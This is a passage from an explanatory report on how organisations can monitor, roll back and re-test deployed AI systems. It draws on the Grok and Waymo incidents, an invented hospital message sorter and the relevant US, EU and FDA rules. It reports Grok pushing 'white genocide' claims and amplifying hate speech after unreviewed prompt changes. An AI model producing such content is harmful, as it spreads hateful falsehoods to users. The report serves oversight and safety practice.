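xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to undo changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which calls the change unauthorised and acknowledges that it circumvented the usual code review. xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't give the time of the reversal, but Grok appeared normal the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

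The second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI (2025), an update to software separate from the language model added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, including some to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". As a result, Grok reinforced hate speech already in the conversation. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but they didn't disable Grok on X until about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. By then the update had been live for 16 hours. The company had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier.

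xAI described a long series of tests for each new model, both alone and connected to X. It didn't say whether anyone had run those tests on this update, which left the model itself unchanged. Afterwards it deleted the instructions, simulated the conversations that had gone wrong, and added new checks before release.

There may have been a second cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but later blamed only the outdated instructions. When a company makes two changes within days of each other, it may reverse the wrong one. Switching the chatbot off works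 whatever the cause, and since a day without Grok harms few people, xAI could have done it that morning and investigated afterwards.

The repair didn't end the problem for good. In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has restricted its cars before repairing them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that its cars drove into closed construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Another seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that Waymo pulled its cars from all highways the next day. Doing this after the April incidents would have prevented the seven in May.

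Waymo returned to freeways in late July, after updating its software. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, and on 6 November another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

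The freeway restriction left most of Waymo's service running. The company still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). But it loses business, especially airport trips, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

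It isn't clear that the ban improves safety overall. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the construction zones, and Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told reporters that driverless cars remain safer than human drivers. If passengers switch to taxis with human drivers, some may have crashes that Waymo would have avoided. But the DMV was concerned about construction workers, who are at risk from these cars even if they never ride in one, and it had already seen one set of corrections fail. This time the restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

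Past repairs give the DMV reason to be strict. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal investigators are examining whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. A restriction is safer than a patch because it's easier to confirm that a car has stayed off the freeway than that it will recognise every construction zone. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles by 30 November. Ten days earlier, it was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes.

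### Whether any front-line worker should be able to stop a system

In Michigan, the nurses noticed the problem but the committee had the authority to act. If any nurse could have paused the alerts, the hospital might have acted days sooner. Front-line workers are also there at night and at weekends, and if they can pause a system themselves, they don't have to persuade a manager who hasn't seen the problem.

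One argument against letting any nurse stop the sorter is that needless stops would add up. Suppose 30 nurses at the invented hospital work with the sorter, and each has a 1% chance in any week of stopping it without good reason. At least one of them would then stop a sound sorter about one week in four (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%). Even a careful nurse could make this mistake, because the sorter normally misses three urgent messages a week, and a nurse who finds one can't tell from that message alone whether the rate has changed. Nurses who fear for their jobs may also judge the sorter harshly.

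The switch's effect matters more than the number of people who can use it. If it sends patients back to the old queue, each needless day causes nearly eight additional long delays. If it brings back the March version or starts a second skim, a mistake does very little harm. Any nurse should therefore be able to start a second skim or send one kind of message to a nurse for the rest of the shift. The nurse in charge can bring back the March version, and only the chief nurse or the medical director should be able to return patients to the old queue.

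California has given people outside Waymo a similarly limited power, which they can use without deciding whether driverless cars are safe in general. Under rules from 2026, emergency officials can order a company's driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News adds that the order lasts as long as the incident and that a company whose cars violate it may have its permit restricted or suspended.

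Nurses may still hesitate to use even a limited power. The hospital should promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, as it does for the chief nurse. It should also tell the nurse afterwards what it found. Finlayson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI governance teams tell clinicians when the team has noted a concern and what it has done about it.

### When going back is impossible or harmful

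A developer can't fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), because other people can copy them. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn users about the old one, but it can't delete their copies, and somebody who wants the faulty model for a harmful purpose will keep it. A stop rule is useless after such a release, so the evidence has to be stronger beforehand. Before publishing the weights, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers for some months, so that it can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

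For a deployer, published weights make it easier to reverse an update. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep the earlier version indefinitely, but a hospital that relies on a supplier's servers loses that fallback when the supplier retires the version. Its contract with the supplier should require several months' notice of a retirement. An old version can also become unsafe to use while it is still available, because it may have a security flaw that the update fixed or may not fit rules that the nurses have since changed.

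People also come to depend on a system. Suppose the invented hospital's sorter gets urgent patients such quick replies that many who would once have phoned now write, and urgent messages rise from 300 a week to 400. If the hospital went back to reading messages in order of arrival, and one in five urgent messages still waited longer than a day, there would be 80 long delays a week, compared with 60 before the sorter was introduced. The number would probably exceed 80, because the extra messages would lengthen the queue.

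Dependence on a system is a good reason to withdraw it gradually when the fault allows. The hospital could keep the sorter's urgent flags while it brings in more nurses, and ask patients with serious symptoms to phone. But dependence can also become an excuse for never withdrawing anything, especially if the hospital has let its nurses go and made the old process unworkable. At each renewal, the medical director should ask how many nurses it would take to manage without the sorter for a month, and whether the hospital could still find them.

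## Testing again after a change

After the alarm in June, the invented hospital went back to the March version of its sorter, which still handles the maternity clinic's messages badly. In July the software company offers a repaired update. The test results in the acceptance record are for the March version, so the technical team has to find out which of them still hold for the update before anyone installs it.

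### Changes that can void a result

A new model is the obvious reason to test again, but the results also depend on what surrounds the model:

| What changes | At the invented hospital | Earlier result that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software company replaces the language model inside the sorter | 6 misses in 540 urgent messages |
| Prompt or settings | An engineer shortens the model's instructions to save money | Misses and false alarms |
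| Data source | The sorter starts to read each patient's list of medicines as well as the message | Any test on messages alone |
| User group | A maternity clinic opens | The miss rate, for patients who were not in the test |
| Purpose | Managers use the sorter's estimates to decide who gets the next free appointment | All of them, since nobody tested the sorter for this |
| Human check | Agency nurses take over the evening skim | The finding that nurses catch 40 of 60 urgent messages |

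The software company knows when it changes the model or the prompt, but it doesn't know when the hospital opens a clinic, and the hospital's own technical staff may not know either. The head of digital services is responsible for re-testing, so other managers have to tell him about changes like this. The hospital could add a question to its existing forms for opening clinics and changing rotas, asking whether the change affects who writes or checks messages.

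A change to one AI system can also affect another that uses its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the research centre CERRE that drew on input from members including Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example from surgery. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds its alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The supplier then updates the risk system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those it was tested with, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed.

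### Two legal definitions

US federal agencies and the EU use different definitions of the changes that matter. In memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget defines a "significant modification" as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, so that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead users, overseers or the people affected. The change can be to the AI application or to the conditions in which people use it. An agency must state in its impact assessment what reassessment will follow a significant modification, but the agency chooses the tests.

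Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

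Suppose that both definitions applied to the invented hospital:

| Change | Significant modification in the US? | Substantial modification in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the underlying model | Yes, if the miss rate moves enough to make the old figure misleading | Yes, if the new model affects compliance and the company had not planned for the change |
| Managers use the sorter to allocate appointments | Yes, because its purpose changes significantly | Yes, if the company assessed it only for sorting messages |
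| The hospital stops the evening skim | Probably, because long delays rise from about one a week to three | Unclear, because the sorter itself stays the same |

The US definition suits an evaluation better, because it depends on whether the old evidence still describes the system. But it is somewhat circular, since the hospital can't tell whether the old miss rate is misleading until it has measured the new one. So the hospital needs a short test after every change to find out whether it needs a long one. Replaying the 540 messages takes little enough effort to serve as the short test.

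The EU definition has heavier consequences. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. However, CERRE points out that EU guidance on product rules does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. Whoever makes the modification becomes the provider, so if the hospital's managers started using the sorter to allocate appointments, the hospital could take on legal duties that used to belong to the software company.

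The definition leaves common cases unclear. CERRE asks whether it covers a supplier that swaps in a newer general-purpose model, or a customer that changes a cut-off in the settings the supplier provides. Changing the cut-off alters no code, but at the invented hospital it could double the number of missed messages. The paper recommends that official guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including changes to human oversight, which would help with the evening skim. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject.

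### Testing the July update

The technical team runs the July update on the 540 urgent messages that the March version has already sorted:

| | Update catches it | Update misses it |
|---|---|---|
| March version catches it | 525 | 9 |
| March version misses it | 3 | 3 |

The update fixes three of the old misses and adds nine new ones, so it misses 12 messages instead of 6, and the miss rate rises from 1.1% to 2.2%.

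The nurses should read the nine new misses before anyone does any statistics. If any of these messages describes chest pain with breathlessness, the update fails, because such a message is on the list of those the sorter must never mark routine. If all nine come from one clinic, the fault is probably real, and the company may be able to find it quickly.

Suppose that the nine have nothing obvious in common. The team then has to ask whether the difference could be luck. The 525 messages that both versions catch and the three that both miss don't help to compare them, so the comparison rests on the other 12. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to three, in either direction, is

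p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 2¹² = 598 / 4,096 ≈ 0.15.

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 12 messages could favour the update. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, so the team has not shown that the update is worse.

It hasn't shown that the update is as good, either. With b new misses and c fixed ones among n messages, an approximate 95% interval for the change in the miss rate is

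(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 9, c = 3 and n = 540, this gives 1.1 ± 1.3 percentage points. In a week with 270 urgent messages, the update might add anywhere from zero to six misses.

### Who has to prove what

The same result can justify installing the update or refusing it:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Install unless somebody shows that the update is worse | p = 0.15 | Install |
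| Install if the estimated miss rate is at most 3% | 2.2% | Install |
| Install if the upper limit of the miss rate is at most 3% | 3.8% | Refuse |
| Install if the update adds at most one percentage point, even at the upper limit | 2.4 points | Refuse |

None of these rules is absurd, so the hospital should choose one before the update arrives, for the same reason it set the original threshold before the first test.

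The hospital should normally put the burden of proof on the update, because the March version works and the hospital knows its faults. The best estimates also favor the March version. It leads to about 1.5 long delays a week, including those of pregnant patients. If the update handles pregnant patients well but misses six other urgent messages a week, a third of which get past the evening skim, it leads to about two. Keeping the March version and having a nurse read all the maternity messages would reduce the delays to about 1.1 a week. The medical director can reasonably refuse the update based on these estimates, even though p is 0.15.

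A strict rule requires a bigger test. With 540 urgent messages, even a tie, in which the update fixed six misses and added six, would fail the last rule in the table because the upper limit would be 1.3 percentage points. With 1,350 messages and disagreements at the same rate, a tie would pass, with an upper limit of 0.8 points. A test of that size would also have about an 80% chance of detecting an update that really doubled the misses. The team already has 540, so it needs about three more weeks of labelling.

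The new messages should include some from pregnant women. The original test set has none, so it can show what the update broke but not whether it fixed the problem the hospital wanted fixed. If the clinic's patients have sent six urgent messages a week since May, the team can add about 60. The hospital should also find out whether the software company has seen the six original misses, because if it has, they are no longer a fair test.

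The lenient rule at the top of the table also lets misses build up over several updates. Suppose another update in the autumn also fixes three misses and adds nine. Compared with the July update, it would again have a p of 0.15 and pass. The sorter would then miss 18 of the 540 messages, three times as many as in March, though no single update would have failed. The team should compare every update with the version the medical director originally accepted, as well as with the one in use.

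The hospital's other rules have to match its decision about the update. Its nightly replay sets off an alarm at 10 misses, so an update that misses 12 would trigger the alarm on its first night. The acceptance record also requires the sorter to stop after any change to the model. If the medical director installs the update, she has to sign a new record with new baselines. The technical team should not just raise the alarm level to prevent the alarm.

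The choice of baseline also affects how one judges OpenAI's 29 October 2026 update to the free version of ChatGPT. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the company wanted the model, GPT-6 Luna, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, but in OpenAI's own tests the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. It still made fewer factual errors than the model OpenAI had offered in August. OpenAI may have been right that most users would prefer the update, but a clinic that used the free version to draft health advice would have had good reason to keep the earlier version and could not have done so.

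### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers agree the rules for an update before they build it. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the data, the performance measures, the pass marks and how the update will reach users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

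If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. Unlisted changes follow the ordinary rules, which generally require a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself usually also requires a new submission.

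If the invented hospital's sorter counted as a medical device, the software company's plan might let the company retrain the model on newer messages twice a year, as long as the upper limit of the miss rate stayed below 3% on at least 1,350 fresh urgent messages. The plan would not cover replacing the model with one from another developer or having the sorter write replies to patients.

The 2022 law also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers often get a device authorised by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version later changed under the plan.

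The EU AI Act's *Recital 128* (2024) similarly states that changes in a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. This gives providers an incentive to describe future changes broadly. A plan that allows "improvements to the model" would cover almost anything, and the assessor would have approved changes that nobody could have tested. The FDA takes the better approach by insisting on specific changes and pass marks.

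Even a good plan doesn't replace the hospital's own re-test. In CERRE's surgical example, the update to the risk system fell within an approved plan but could still disrupt the alarm on the ward.

### What the developer and the deployer each know

Re-testing, like monitoring, needs knowledge from both the software company and the hospital. The company may know, for example, that it trained the July update on more messages about pregnancy, and the hospital knows which mistakes hurt its patients. But the specialists whose views Rao and colleagues collected complained that too little information is shared about data, model components and incidents.

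One reason is that each party can think the result is somebody else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. Engineers build AI systems from existing modules that many people work on in turn, and those interviewed often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were for whoever came before or after them in the chain to answer.

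This is the problem of many hands, spread across several organisations. The software company can say that customers should check their own use, and the hospital's technical staff can say they installed what the supplier sent, so an update may reach patients before anyone has tested how it handles urgent messages. Interviews with 27 engineers can't show how often this leads to harm, but they suggest that a general appeal to responsibility won't prevent it. Widder and Nafus argue against guidelines that assume somebody can see and control the whole system. They want people to take responsibility for their own part and for their relations with those next to them in the chain.

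For the hospital and the software company, those relations are mostly a matter of contract:

| Contract term | Why the invented hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed, dated version that changes only when the hospital agrees | Test results keep describing the system in use |
| Twelve weeks' notice of an update or retirement | The team has time to test, and to test again if the update fails |
| A list of what changed, including prompts, filters and connected systems | The team knows which kinds of message to add to the test |
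| Access to both versions during the notice period | The team can run the same messages through each |
| Prompt warning of faults that other customers report | The hospital doesn't have to discover every fault for itself |

Keeping to a dated version is called version pinning, and several large developers offer it to businesses that build on their models. The team needs twelve weeks because it takes about five weeks to collect 1,350 urgent messages and another week to read the disagreements and decide, and the team has to repeat the work if the update fails. It could shorten the wait by labelling fresh messages all year round. Security fixes can't wait for testing, so the contract should let the company install them at once, and the hospital should add a second evening skim until it has finished testing.

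The hospital also needs a way to test a model that it can't inspect. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies in that position to query the service and observe its answers, or to give their test data to the supplier and get the results back. Querying the service is safer, because the hospital keeps its test messages to itself and counts the results on its own.

Pinning a model version doesn't protect a customer if the developer retires it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface still had it. The invented hospital's software company buys the model from somebody else, so it can promise the hospital twelve weeks' notice only if its own supplier gives it more than that.

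A forced retirement shifts the burden of proof. If the March version is about to disappear, refusing the July update means sending patients back to the old queue, with more than 50 long delays a week instead of about two. The medical director would then be right to install an update that she should ordinarily refuse. She could add a second evening skim to make up for some of the extra misses. Suppliers know this, and a supplier that retires the old version at short notice can get almost any update accepted.

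### Changes behind a pinned version

Pinning a model version keeps the model the same, but the servers and software that run it can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made several Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025, although the models had not changed.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong servers once were likely to have later requests sent there too, so some had a much worse experience than others. On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.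 At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes caused the code to discard the most likely word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other, and nobody connected them with particular changes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

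A test can easily miss a fault of this size. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, the fault will affect about eight questions in a test of 1,000. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point. If the model normally gets 80% right, chance alone often moves the score by more than that. At the invented hospital, similarly, about four of the 540 test messages would go to the wrong server each night, and the count would reach the alarm level of 10 only if the sorter missed all four.

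Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. But seven months later it had to publish a similar account. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding tool and two related products to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short.

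Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the tests it ran. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the tool's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments had also made it harder for staff to reproduce the problem. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests for every change to the tool's instructions, release riskier changes gradually and have more staff use the same version as the public.

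The problems of 2025 affected customers who used Anthropic's API directly, but those of 2026 did not. A deployer that pins a version and writes its own instructions therefore avoids some unannounced changes, but it still has to test the live service.

In both years users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it, but complaints can also rise when the model has not changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers think people had become used to better models and raised their standards.

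If the invented hospital's nurses say the sorter has got worse, the technical team should replay the 540 messages several times and compare each answer with the one from March. New misses that recur in every run would point to a change in the system, and the head of digital services should ask the company what it has altered. If the answers match, the system may still have a small or intermittent fault, but the team should also check whether patients are writing about different things and whether the nurses now expect more of the sorter than in March.
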